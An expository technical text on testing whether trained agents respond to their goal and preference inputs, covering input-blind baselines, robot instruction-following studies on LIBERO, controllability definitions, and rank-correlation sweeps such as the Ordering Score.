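For most real tasks, nobody can calculate how well an input-blind agent would do, but a developer can train one and measure its score. The developer keeps the network, data and training time the same, but replaces the goal in every training example with the same blank input. In testing, the developer gives the agent that blank input and scores it against the usual goals. An agent can reach that score without seeing the goal.

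If this input-blind baseline scores 90 per cent, a full agent's 95 per cent is weak evidence that it uses the goal. The full agent may still use the goal, because an agent can use information it doesn't need. A low baseline score is also inconclusive on its own, because training may have gone badly and a better input-blind agent might score higher.

A quicker check is to blank the trained agent's goal input. This tests that particular agent, but if it never saw a blank goal during training, it may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it needed the goal.

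### Robots that can infer the task from the scene

The best evidence on ignored goals comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate human demonstrations. Many compare their models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Its four commonly used suites are Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

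Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA without instructions and compared it with the ordinary version.

| Test | Success without instructions (%) | Success with instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |
| RoboCasa (24 kitchen tasks) | 44.6 | 47.8 |

In Spatial, Object and Long, each scene comes with one task, so a model can learn what to do from the picture alone. It can't do this in Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. The input-blind model scored 9.8 per cent there, close to the 1/N (10 per cent) that theory predicts for an agent that completes one task per episode. By the same reasoning, the ordinary model's 97.4 per cent on Goal implies a goal sensitivity of at least 0.87. Its high scores on the other three suites are not evidence that it uses the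 instructions.

Information theory explains why training permits a model to ignore its instruction. Let H be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the model has seen the scene. *APT* (2026) explains that knowing the instruction can reduce uncertainty about the correct action by at most H, so the best model without instructions has a training loss at most H higher than the best model with them. If every scene has one task, H is zero and the instruction does not lower the training loss. If ten tasks are equally likely in a scene, H is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

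Lian and colleagues also tested their input-blind model on SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images differ from the training data, and it almost never succeeded. It may have failed because the images were unfamiliar, so the result doesn't show that the tasks require language. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) cites other work in which models often completed standard SimplerEnv tasks without instructions.

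In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from models that had already been trained. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used open model, still completed 98.2 per cent of the Object tasks but only 10.0 per cent of the Goal tasks. π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, fell to 26.8 per cent on the Object tasks. Lian and colleagues' model reached 99.6 per cent on those tasks without ever receiving an instruction, so removing the instructions probably disrupted π0 rather than depriving it of information it needed.

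### Rewording the instruction

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) was one of the first systematic warnings. It altered the LIBERO benchmark in seven ways, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instructions, and tested ten models. Rewording the instructions cut success by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only 16 points, from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent.

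Robustness to rewording is what a developer would hope to see from a model that understands language, but a model that ignores language also has it. Fei and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on Object as before. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried on with the original task. (They report a large drop from blank instructions only on the Long suite. Fang and colleagues found it on Goal instead, which fits the design of the benchmark better.)

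A model can do well on *LIBERO-PRO* when instructions are paraphrased and still fail when the task changes. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that π0.5, the successor to π0, scores 95.8 per cent on paraphrased instructions but only 0.8 per cent when the task itself changes. *Leap-VLA*'s own model scores lower on paraphrases, at 85.7 per cent, but completes 20.4 per cent of the changed tasks. Ranking the two models by their paraphrase scores would put π0.5 first, which is the wrong order for choosing a robot that follows instructions.

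### Asking for something else in the same scene

A more direct test keeps the scene the same and asks for another object that the robot can see and reach. Jiang, Cao and colleagues ran this test with four models on LIBERO-Object in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026). Two of them, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict video. The table combines the paper's results for the original and changed instructions.

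| Model | Moves the original object when asked for it (%) | Moves the original object when asked for another (%) | Moves the other object when asked for it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 84.4 | 1.3 |

The first two columns give the two sides of the consistency condition for the original object. All four models pass, because the robot is always more likely to move the object when asked for it. But the gain is only 5 points for FastWAM and 8 for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, compared with 29 for π0.5. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on real robots in six scenes. π0.5 completed the task with the requested object in 5.8 per cent of trials and with the original object instead in 74.2 per cent. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3 and 90.8 per cent.

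Fang and colleagues wrote 50 alternative tasks for LIBERO scenes and recorded which objects the gripper touched and which tasks the robot finished. The touch records matter because a robot that fails a new task may have understood the request but lacked the skill. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7 per cent of trials on average and the object from the original task in 83.6 per cent, so skill was not the main problem. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8 and 65.6 per cent. When the researchers removed the original object from 15 of these scenes, the three models they tested touched the requested object in 64 per cent of trials, up from 39.

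It also matters which part of the instruction changes. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing scenes and tested π0.5 on them. Its success rate was 93.8 per cent on the 40 original tasks and 21.4 per cent on the new ones. The rate was 29.3 per cent when they changed the object to pick up, and zero in 260 attempts when they changed the place to put it. Hou and Zhao counted only completed tasks, so some of these failures could be due to a lack of skill. But training on one of the tasks alone raised success from under 4 per cent to 90, so π0.5 could learn at least that one.

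*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) found that a robot was worse at following instructions in familiar layouts than in new scenes. By the more lenient of the paper's two measures, the robot succeeded in 41.6 per cent of trials on new instances of its tasks, but in only 16.1 per cent when the researchers changed the instruction in a layout from its training. A familiar layout gives the robot the most opportunity to repeat what it learned in training instead of following the new instruction, so a test that uses only new scenes can miss the problem.

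### Nonsense and silence

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx", and the robots moved almost exactly as before. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed the salad dressing bottle, the arm went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing, so the models were ignoring part of the camera image as well as the words.

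Nonsense instructions do affect some models. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, success at the original Object task fell from 98.5 to 52.8 per cent for GR00T N1.7 and from 99.6 to 49.2 per cent for LingBot-VA. But when the instruction asked for a different object, the models still completed the original task 90.9 and 84.4 per cent of the time. A likely explanation is that odd sentences disrupt the network, while any instruction of the familiar kind triggers the familiar movement. A tester who ran only the nonsense comparison might therefore wrongly conclude that both models follow instructions fairly well, when the drop shows only that the words have some effect.

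Jang and colleagues tested what robots do when given no task. They ran six models in the shared scene of LIBERO-Goal, starting each from the same 200 initial states with the same random seeds, and varied only the instruction. With an empty instruction, every model started to move in every episode, and five of the six completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5 to 94.0 per cent of episodes. The ordinary success rate would count many of these episodes as failures at the designated task, without showing that the robot had completed a different one. Outside the laboratory, a robot could receive an empty instruction when speech recognition drops a sentence.

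The timing of an instruction can also matter. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) found that a robot often ignores a new instruction once it has committed to the old one.

### Robots that did follow the words

The clearest successes come from LIBERO-Goal, where training had paired one scene with ten different instructions. Jang and colleagues cite an experiment by Xie and Alanwar in which OpenVLA-OFT received the instruction for another of the ten tasks and completed that task in 97 per cent of episodes. A model of the same design almost never completed Fang and colleagues' alternative tasks. In Jang and colleagues' own tests, the instruction determined which task two versions of GR00T N1.7 carried out. But when the instruction described an impossible action, both versions still completed some task in 61 to 73 per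 cent of episodes.

π0 partly succeeded on the 15 spatial tasks that Fang and colleagues wrote. It touched the requested object in 70.9 per cent of trials and the original one in 37.1 per cent. These add up to more than 100 because the gripper sometimes touched both, and the window rule again counted contact at any time. The first figure therefore somewhat overstates how well π0 followed the instruction. It completed the requested task in 34.4 per cent of trials and the original one in 19.1 per cent.

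An agent that follows an instruction in one arrangement of objects may also be relying on a memorised link between words and places. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six models on LIBERO-Object and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the location of the scene's original task. The three π models mostly changed direction, but they went to where the requested object had stood during training, although it was now somewhere else. When the researchers moved the object and kept its instruction, π0.5 reached it in 42 of 200 episodes, and the other five models almost never did.

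This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually goes for the original object. Both could be true if different targets often occupied the same location in training, because a robot that went to the requested object's training location would then reach the original object. The two groups may also have used differently trained versions of the model. Either way, a tester who records only success or failure cannot tell a robot that ignores the instruction from one that responds to it but goes to the wrong place.

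An agent can also learn to link a word to a movement instead of an object. In a coffee-making task that recombined positions and colours, *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time when the instruction named a position, but only 5 per cent of the time when it named a colour. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. The arm moved down when the instruction contained the word "red", wherever the red object was.

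## Deciding what counts as responding

Before running a test, the tester has to decide which changes in behaviour count as a response. A robot arm that moves down whenever its instruction contains the word "red" is responding to its input, but not in the way its user wants. For goals the decision is fairly simple, because the user wants the agent to reach the goal, and goal sensitivity measures how much the command contributes to that. The expected response to a preference weight is less clear. An operator who raises the delivery robot's safety weight from 0.2 to 0.3 may expect a slightly slower robot, a much slower one, or no change if the best way of driving is still the same.

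### A definition with one part left open

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changes in preference yield the desired changes in behaviour. Their formal version treats the trained agent as a mapping from weights w to a return vector v(w). For each objective d, the tester chooses a function f_d that scores how well the returns match the weights, and averages it over the range of weights:

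CO_d = average over w of f_d(w, v(w))

Adding up CO_d over the objectives can hide large differences between them. With rank correlation as the score, the Snake agent got −0.160 for food, −0.655 for remains and 0.959 for avoiding deaths, which add up to 0.144 out of a possible 3. An agent that got 0.048 on every objective would have the same total, although its user could control almost nothing.

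The definition requires the mapping to be predictable, meaning that returns depend on the weights in a structured way, and distinguishable, meaning that different weights produce measurably different returns. An agent whose returns change randomly with the weights meets only the second requirement, and an input-blind agent fails it. Agent C from the earlier illustration, which gives users the opposite of what they ask for, meets both requirements as worded, because only f_d accounts for the intended direction.

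Most of the assumptions therefore come from the choice of f_d. Cosine similarity assumes that returns should be proportional to weights. Rank correlation assumes that the return on each objective rises with its own weight, which de las Heras Molins and colleagues call a natural but often implicit assumption. Some choices, such as w_d × v_d, do not measure control. With that choice, the total is realised utility, on which the input-blind agent B came first. Subtracting the average weight from w_d leaves only the covariance part, which is zero for any input-blind agent. A tester can check any proposed score by confirming that it gives every input-blind agent the same known value, however skilled the agent is.

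### Moving with the weights or landing in the right place

Yang and colleagues instead say that the preference should keep the agent's behaviour "within the preference region on the Pareto frontier". Each preference has its own part of the frontier, and the agent responds correctly if its returns fall there. A tester could apply this standard to a single preference setting, whereas rank correlation only compares settings with one another.

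An agent can meet one standard and fail the other. A robot that always drives faster than the user wants, but slows down every time the safety weight rises, has a perfect rank correlation and may never land in the right region. If the regions are wide, a robot can also land in the right one every time and still speed up after some small increases in the safety weight.

Part of the disagreement comes from two ways of reading the weights. Linear scalarisation treats them as exchange rates, so weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety make one unit of speed worth one and a half units of safety. The best choice for the delivery robot is then moderate driving, which scores 7 on each. A user who reads the same weights as proportions wants one and a half times as much speed as safety, and none of the robot's driving options provides that. Yang and colleagues object that linear scalarisation does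 not guarantee a desired trade-off, which matters most to users who have a particular balance in mind. It helps to know before testing which reading the developer used in training, because an agent that is perfect under one can fail under the other.

A region is a suitable criterion when a setting has to produce a stated result without supervision. When someone adjusts a dial while watching the robot, it may be enough for the behavior to change consistently in the right direction.

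### Direction, size and side effects

The weakest requirement a tester can set is that the agent's behavior changes in the intended direction when its input changes. Someone who chooses a setting and then leaves the agent unsupervised also needs to know how large the change is, preferably in physical units and compared with a minimum the tester set before the test.

The size of a response can vary a great deal with conditions. Mousa and colleagues ran their four-legged robot with balanced weights and with a weight of 0.8 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others, five times per condition. Compared with balanced weights, favouring stability reduced the body's peak tilt by 59.0 per cent during fast movement, 19.4 per cent on a replayed route and 8.7 per cent during slow movement. The change was in the right direction in all three cases, but an operator who had tested only fast movement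 would greatly overestimate the effect at low speed.

The setting may also affect objectives that the user did not mean to change. The tracking setting, which is meant to make the robot follow its movement commands closely, cut position error by 24 to 39 per cent but raised the energy used per metre by 13 to 60 per cent. Some change in other objectives is legitimate, because raising one preference weight always lowers another, and here the user had reduced the weight on efficiency from a third to 0.1.

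A tester can still ask whether the loss on other objectives is reasonable. During slow movement, the stability setting reduced tilt by 8.7 per cent but raised velocity error from 0.33 to 2.20 metres per second, a trade-off few operators would accept. Side effects matter most when another objective has a hard limit, such as when the battery must last until the robot gets home.

A setting meant to serve one goal sometimes serves it less well than another setting does. In the fast trials, the average position error was 1.19 metres under the tracking setting and 0.92 metres under the stability setting, so an operator who wanted the robot to keep to its route at speed would have done better to choose stability.

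### Actions and outcomes

An agent responds in its actions if the policy chooses differently in the same situation when the preference weights change. It responds in its outcomes if the returns, or physical results such as energy use, change. A robot may change its actions but not the outcome by switching to another gait that uses just as much energy. A robot stuck behind a crowd may choose a higher speed and still be unable to move faster. Small differences in action can also add up over an episode to a large difference in outcome.

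Mousa and colleagues use both kinds of response, for different purposes. Their training objective includes an extra term that favours different actions for different weights. An agent could satisfy this term by pursuing an objective less as its weight rises, so the right direction has to come from the rewards. They used returns to judge whether the finished policy was controllable. Over 100 randomly drawn preferences, the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return averaged 0.843.

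The agent's actions are better evidence than outcomes for testing whether the network uses the preference weights at all, or for locating a fault. A claim that users can control the agent needs evidence about outcomes.

Whether an agent appears to respond to its input can depend on which outcome is measured. During training, the tracking objective rewarded the robot mainly for matching the commanded velocity. On the real robot, the tracking setting reduced position error in all three conditions but increased velocity error by 11 per cent on the replayed route, 72 per cent in fast movement and 32 per cent in slow movement. Mousa and colleagues suggest that more aggressive corrections reduce the drift in position that builds up over time. A tester who measured only velocity error would have reported that the setting had the opposite of its intended effect. Even velocity error was not quite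 what the robot had learned to improve, because the training reward levels off once the error is large, while the test's root-mean-square error gives large errors extra weight. Choosing the measure in advance and reporting the training return next to it guards against picking whichever result looks best.

Testers also have to decide how soon a response must come. Halfway through a game of Tetris, De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights from favoring quick drops and clearing several lines at once to favoring rotating pieces. The agent then rotated pieces much more often, but only after a short delay, which they attribute to the memory in its network. A delay like that is harmless in Tetris but might not be for a robot approaching a school.

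### What a perfect agent must do

For an agent that always maximises the weighted return, a short derivation shows to what extent raising an objective's weight must raise its return. Let v be the best available return vector for weights w, and v′ the best for weights w′.

1. Each vector is best for its own weights, so w · v ≥ w · v′ and w′ · v′ ≥ w′ · v.
2. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives (w − w′) · (v − v′) ≥ 0.

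For the delivery robot at weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the left-hand side is 0.6 × 8 + (−0.6) × (−8) = 9.6.

Economists have long known this inequality as the law of supply. *A Simple Characterization of Supply Correspondences* (Krishnamoorthy and Kushnir, 2022) states it for a firm that chooses the most profitable production plan at given prices, and proves it by the same addition, with prices in place of weights and quantities in place of returns. *Lecture Notes for Theory of Value* (Pourbabaee, 2021) proves a version in which a single parameter changes.

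The inequality concerns all the objectives together, so it doesn't by itself show that the return on one objective rises with its weight. However, multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, as Krishnamoorthy and Kushnir also show for prices, so we can rescale the weights before applying the inequality. Suppose the weights on three objectives go from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Doubling the new weights gives (1.2, 0.4, 0.4), which differs from the old weights only in the first place, by 1. The inequality then reduces to 1 × (change in the first return) ≥ 0. In general, **a perfect agent's return on an objective cannot fall when its weight rises and the ratios among the other weights stay the same.** With two objectives there is only one other weight, so the condition on ratios always holds.

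However, the return may stay the same. As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, each policy's weighted return is a linear function of the weights, so the best available value forms a surface made of flat pieces. A policy that supplies a whole piece is the best choice over a range of weights. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves the corresponding result for a system that decides when sensors should transmit. As the weight on the cost of transmitting rises, the best policy never transmits more often, and the frequency changes only in steps.

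These steps conflict with a strict reading of distinguishability, because a perfect agent should behave identically at some different weights. They also lower the rank correlation between the agent's weights and returns. If a tester runs a perfect delivery robot at speed weights from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, it drives slowly at four settings, moderately at three and fast at four. Spearman's rank correlation is then 0.94 when equal returns share a rank.

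An agent can satisfy the inequality and still perform badly. For example, an agent that earns (5, 5) at equal weights and (4, 3) at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfies it, although its second behaviour is worse on both objectives. A stricter check is whether w · v(w) ≥ w · v(w′) for every pair of settings, which means that no user would gain by entering someone else's weights. This check is the counterpart of consistency for goals, and an input-blind agent passes both.

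The derivation also assumes that the agent maximises only the weighted return. Mousa and colleagues add the same reward for a normal gait under every preference. This reward cancels out in the two-line proof, so the inequality still holds, but the rescaling step fails because doubling the weights would change their importance relative to the gait reward. Even a perfect policy for such an agent could lose some return on an objective when that objective's weight rises.

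### Objectives that support each other

With three or more objectives, the ratios among the other weights usually change from one random draw to the next, and the return on an objective can then fall even though its weight has risen. Give the delivery robot a third objective, care of the parcels, and suppose that every way of driving earns the same for care as for safety:

| Way of driving | Return vector (speed, safety, care) | Score at weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | Score at weights 0.65, 0.3, 0.05 |
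|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 2, 2) | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Moderate | (7, 7, 7) | 7 | 7 |
| Slow | (2, 10, 10) | 7.6 | 4.8 |

Between the two settings, the weight on safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but the safety return drops from 10 to 2 because the best way of driving changes from slow to fast. At the first setting, the large weight on care also raised the safety return. The inequality still holds, with a left-hand side of 0.35 × 8 + 0.1 × (−8) + (−0.45) × (−8) = 5.6.

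If a tester draws many sets of weights uniformly at random, the rank correlations for this perfect robot are about 0.87 for speed but only 0.45 for safety and for care. A developer who required a correlation of at least 0.7 on every objective would reject this robot, even though it cannot be improved.

Mousa and colleagues found that stability was partly complementary to the other two objectives, and they attribute the spread in each objective's returns to variation in the other two weights. The highest possible value for that robot may be well below 1, and nobody has calculated it, so their average of 0.843 can't be read as 84 per cent of what a perfect policy would achieve.

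When weights are uniformly random, a perfect agent's true rank correlation also has a lower limit of zero, although a small sample may give a negative value by chance. For any fixed ratios among the other weights, a perfect agent's return on an objective does not fall as the weight on that objective rises. This still holds after averaging over the ratios, because they are statistically independent of that weight.

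This helps to separate two results from the games. A perfect agent could in principle produce the correlation of 0.056 for destroying towers, if towers mostly fall as a by-product of pursuing the other objectives. The correlation of −0.655 for eating remains in Snake almost certainly means that training fell short of the best policy for at least some of the weights. The argument applies only approximately, because the 30 weight vectors were evenly spaced instead of random, but −0.655 is far from zero. The tiny reward for remains might explain a correlation near zero, but not, by itself, a strongly negative one.

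### When the right response is none

An unresponsive agent may have found one policy that is best for every preference. A perfect agent with such a policy available would use it at every setting. In the team battle game, for example, input-blind PPO came close to the best observed return on all three objectives. An agent should also ignore the weight on anything it cannot influence. In Pourbabaee's economic example, a sports team's wage bill hardly depends on how many tickets it sells, so a rise in players' wages gives the team no reason to change the ticket price.

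A tester can check this defence by training a specialist for each objective and comparing the specialists' return vectors. A policy is best for every set of weights only if no other policy earns more on any single objective, because the weights include those that put everything on one objective. If each specialist earns the most only on its own objective, the objectives conflict, and an agent that ignores its input cannot be best for every set of weights. If one specialist matches the others on every objective, the agent may be right not to respond.

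Specialists' scores are only a lower bound on what is achievable, since their own training can go badly. Mousa and colleagues compared their shared policy with three specialists. The stability specialist scored higher on stability (−1.916 against −2.245), so the shared policy had room to respond more strongly. But the shared policy beat the specialists on tracking and efficiency, so a tester who treated the specialists' scores as the limit would have underestimated what the robot could do.

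Even when the defence is right, the weights give the user no control in the conditions tested, and the user should know that. The result also does not show whether the network would respond if there were a trade-off. For example, a delivery robot on an empty pavement may be able to drive fast without being less safe, so its safety setting has to be tested on a pavement with people on it.

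## Sweeping the preferences and computing rank correlations

A perfect agent's return on an objective never falls when that objective's weight rises and the other weights keep their ratios. A tester can check a real agent by running it at a series of weights and seeing whether its returns follow the same order as the weights. The rank correlation between weight and return summarises the result as one number per objective.

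### The procedure

1. Freeze the agent. Its parameters must stop changing, and so must any running averages it uses to rescale its observations. The tester also decides whether the policy takes its most likely action at each step or draws one at random.
2. Choose the weights, including settings near both ends of the range.
3. Fix the number of episodes per setting before looking at any results.
4. Run the episodes and average the return vectors at each setting.
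5. For each objective, rank the settings by weight and again by average return.
6. Compute the correlation between the two rankings, separately for each objective.
7. Estimate the uncertainty, and repeat the sweep on agents trained from other random seeds.

We can spread the weights evenly over all possible combinations, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues did with 30 weight vectors for three objectives. A grid with steps of 0.1 grows quickly, from 66 vectors for three objectives to 1,001 for five. It also contains few high weights. Of the 66 vectors, 11 put no weight on the first objective and only one puts all the weight on it.

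Huang and colleagues instead sweep one objective at a time. They start from a reference set of weights, give objective k a weight of α, and divide the remaining 1 − α among the other objectives in their original ratios. If three objectives start with equal weights, α = 0.6 gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Sweeping five objectives at 11 settings each takes only 55 runs. Because the ratios stay fixed, any fall beyond noise in the return on objective k as α rises is a fault in the agent, whereas on a grid even a perfect agent's return can fall. The sweep covers only a few lines through the space of weights, so it is worth repeating from a second reference set.

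The number of episodes needed depends on how much chance affects the returns. De las Heras Molins and colleagues averaged 2,048 episodes per setting in Tetris, 128 in the team battle game MOBA, and four in Snake, where each episode has 256 snakes. On a physical robot, the tester should also run the settings in random order. If the preference weight rises steadily while the battery drains, the robot's gradual slowing will look like a response to the weight.

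Discounting can hide part of an agent's response. In the three games, the researchers correlated the weights with discounted returns. The discount factor in MOBA was 0.995 per step, so a tower destroyed 1,000 steps into a game of up to 5,000 counts for only 0.7 per cent of its reward. An agent could destroy more towers late in the game with almost no effect on its discounted return. The agent learned to maximise this return, but a user probably cares about the undiscounted total, so it makes sense to report both.

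The tester should rank whole episodes rather than single steps. *LEMUR*, which uses rank correlation to check learned reward functions, warns that a function can rank individual states well and still rank whole behaviours wrongly.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Suppose a tester raises the weight on an objective through five values and the average returns are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The weights have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the returns have ranks 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5.

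Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the ranks:

ρ = cov(R(w), R(v)) / (σ_R(w) σ_R(v))

Here R(w) and R(v) are the ranks of the weights and returns, and the σ terms are the standard deviations of those ranks. When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

In this version, d is the difference between a setting's two ranks and n is the number of settings. The differences in the example are 0, −1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

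Kendall's tau looks at pairs of settings. A pair is concordant if the setting with the higher weight also has the higher return, and discordant if it has the lower one:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Five settings make ten pairs. Only the second and third settings are in the wrong order, so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

The two measures differ most when one setting is far out of place. The sequences 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 each have four discordant pairs, so τ is 0.2 for both. But ρ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, because the first has its highest return at the lowest weight. De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend Kendall if the tester assumes only that returns rise with the weights, and Spearman if some proportionality is also expected. However, Spearman captures proportionality only loosely, because it uses the differences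 between ranks rather than between returns.

Huang and colleagues' Rank Accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, which is 0.9 in the example. Without ties, τ is twice this share minus 1, so the shares of 0.847 and 0.811 that they report for two ways of training a humanoid robot would correspond to τ of about 0.69 and 0.62. The τ values are lower because an agent that responds at random gets half the pairs right, which gives a τ of 0.

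In the earlier illustration, agent A follows its weights, B ignores them and C reverses them. Spearman's rho on both objectives is 1 for A, undefined for B and −1 for C. It is undefined for B because all of B's returns are the same, so their ranks have a standard deviation of zero and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0.

### Rank correlations in three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues computed Spearman's rho for the one agent in each game that received preference weights. The intervals in the last column come from a standard approximation for rank correlations, using 30 settings.

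| Game | Objective | Spearman's rho | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.874 | 0.72 to 0.95 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.695 | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| MOBA | Avoiding death | 0.520 | 0.17 to 0.75 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.737 | 0.48 to 0.88 |
| MOBA | Destroying towers | 0.056 | −0.31 to 0.41 |
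| Snake | Eating food | −0.160 | −0.49 to 0.21 |
| Snake | Eating remains | −0.655 | −0.83 to −0.35 |
| Snake | Avoiding death | 0.959 | 0.90 to 0.98 |

In Tetris, each of the three weights has a clear positive correlation with the return on its own objective. Snake has both the best and worst results in the table. The estimates for towers and food are too uncertain to draw conclusions from. The true correlation could be as high as 0.4 for towers and slightly positive for food.

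The researchers put an asterisk on correlations with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the probability that an agent with no association between weights and returns would get a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed by chance. The correlation of 0.520 for avoiding death in MOBA has an asterisk, but with 30 settings a correlation needs to be about 0.57 or larger to meet that threshold. The usual test statistic, t = ρ √[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)], is 3.22 here, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. Either the asterisk is a mistake or the calculation used more points than the paper describes. A p-value of 0.003 is still good evidence of some association, even allowing for the nine correlations in the table. The other six marked correlations do have p-values below 0.001.

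A more serious limit is that each figure describes a single trained agent, which the researchers picked from 30 for its success at the game and its return under equal weights. Neither criterion measures how well an agent responds to its preferences, so the selected agent may respond better or worse than the other 29. The p-values and intervals describe only how this agent behaves across weights, not how often the training method produces a controllable agent. The other agents already existed, so the researchers could have answered that question by running the same sweep on all 30.

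They also left out the correlations for the two input-blind agents, because those agents don't use the weights. Computing them would still have been a useful check on the procedure. With 30 settings, an input-blind agent's correlation should fall between −0.36 and 0.36 about 95 per cent of the time. If it regularly falls outside that range, something other than the agent's response, such as the order of the runs, is linking the weights to the returns.

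### How many settings a sweep needs

With few settings, a permutation test is safer than the t formula. The tester shuffles the returns among the weights many times, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a correlation at least as far from zero as the real one. Five settings have only 120 possible orders. Two of these give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/120, or 0.017. The correlation of 0.9 in the worked example has a p-value of 0.083. A sweep needs at least seven settings to be able to reach a p-value below 0.001.

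To see how much the correlation depends on the particular episodes, the tester can resample episodes with replacement within each setting, recompute the averages and the correlation, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting correlations is an approximate interval for that agent. Differences between training seeds need a separate estimate. Huang and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over three trained agents per method. Three is a small sample, but it shows that Rank Accuracy varied by 0.047 for one method and 0.001 for another.

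### The Ordering Score

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, built a benchmark for preference-conditioned agents around a simulated city. The agent divides limited resources among demands by adding or removing one unit of production at a time, and the objectives depend on what the city produces. Besides hypervolume, they report a rank correlation called the Ordering Score. The algorithm works as follows:

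1. Pick an objective and raise its weight from 0 to 1 in equal steps. Share the remaining weight among the other objectives at random.
2. Run the policy once at each step, without randomness in its actions, and record the value of the chosen objective.
3. Compute Spearman's rho between this sequence of values and the same values sorted from lowest to highest.
4. Rescale the result to (ρ + 1) / 2, so that it lies between 0 and 1.
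5. Repeat with new random shares, do the same for every objective, and average everything.

Because of the rescaling, an Ordering Score of 0.5 means no association on average, though it is easy to misread as a moderate one. On Problem 6c, which has 100 demands, 100 resources and five objectives, the network with the highest hypervolume (33.7 in the paper's units) had the lowest Ordering Score, 0.54. That converts back to a correlation of 0.08, so there was almost no consistent link between its preference weights and its results. Another network had a hypervolume of only 7.9 but an Ordering Score of 0.82, which converts to a correlation of 0.64.

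An earlier version of the paper reports a similar pattern on all three problems of this size. In each, a plain network had the lowest hypervolume and the highest Ordering Score, while two networks designed for graph data had higher hypervolume and lower Ordering Scores. Jiang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the plain network finds stable solutions that follow the preferences but are far from the best available.

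The two leading methods have nearly the same hypervolume on Problem 5c. The table shows means over five seeds, with hypervolume as a share of the ideal value.

| Method | Hypervolume | Ordering Score | Ordering Score as a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto Set Learning | 0.924 | 0.647 | 0.29 |
| PD-MORL | 0.903 | 0.751 | 0.50 |
| Preference-conditioned PPO | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.83 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 0.405 | 0.488 | −0.02 |

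The top three hypervolumes differ by less than Pareto Set Learning's spread between seeds of 0.099. Pareto Set Learning and PPO differ by 0.27 in Ordering Score, which is more than their spreads of 0.056 and 0.076. A user who wanted to control the city planner would have good reason to choose PPO, although it ranks third by hypervolume.

The score could depend on how the tester divides the remaining weight among the other objectives, because even a perfect agent can lose return on the chosen objective if these shares change during a sweep. The paper's pseudocode doesn't specify whether the shares change. When the researchers varied how evenly they drew the shares on two difficult problems, the mean score stayed fairly stable.

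### Ties and constant returns

Step 3 of the algorithm compares the values with their own sorted order rather than with the weights. The two comparisons give the same result when all the values are different, but when some are equal, the first gives a higher score to an agent that responds in steps, because any sequence that never falls is already sorted and scores 1. The perfect delivery robot, which has three ways of driving across 11 settings, gets a rho of 0.94 against the weights but an Ordering Score of 1.

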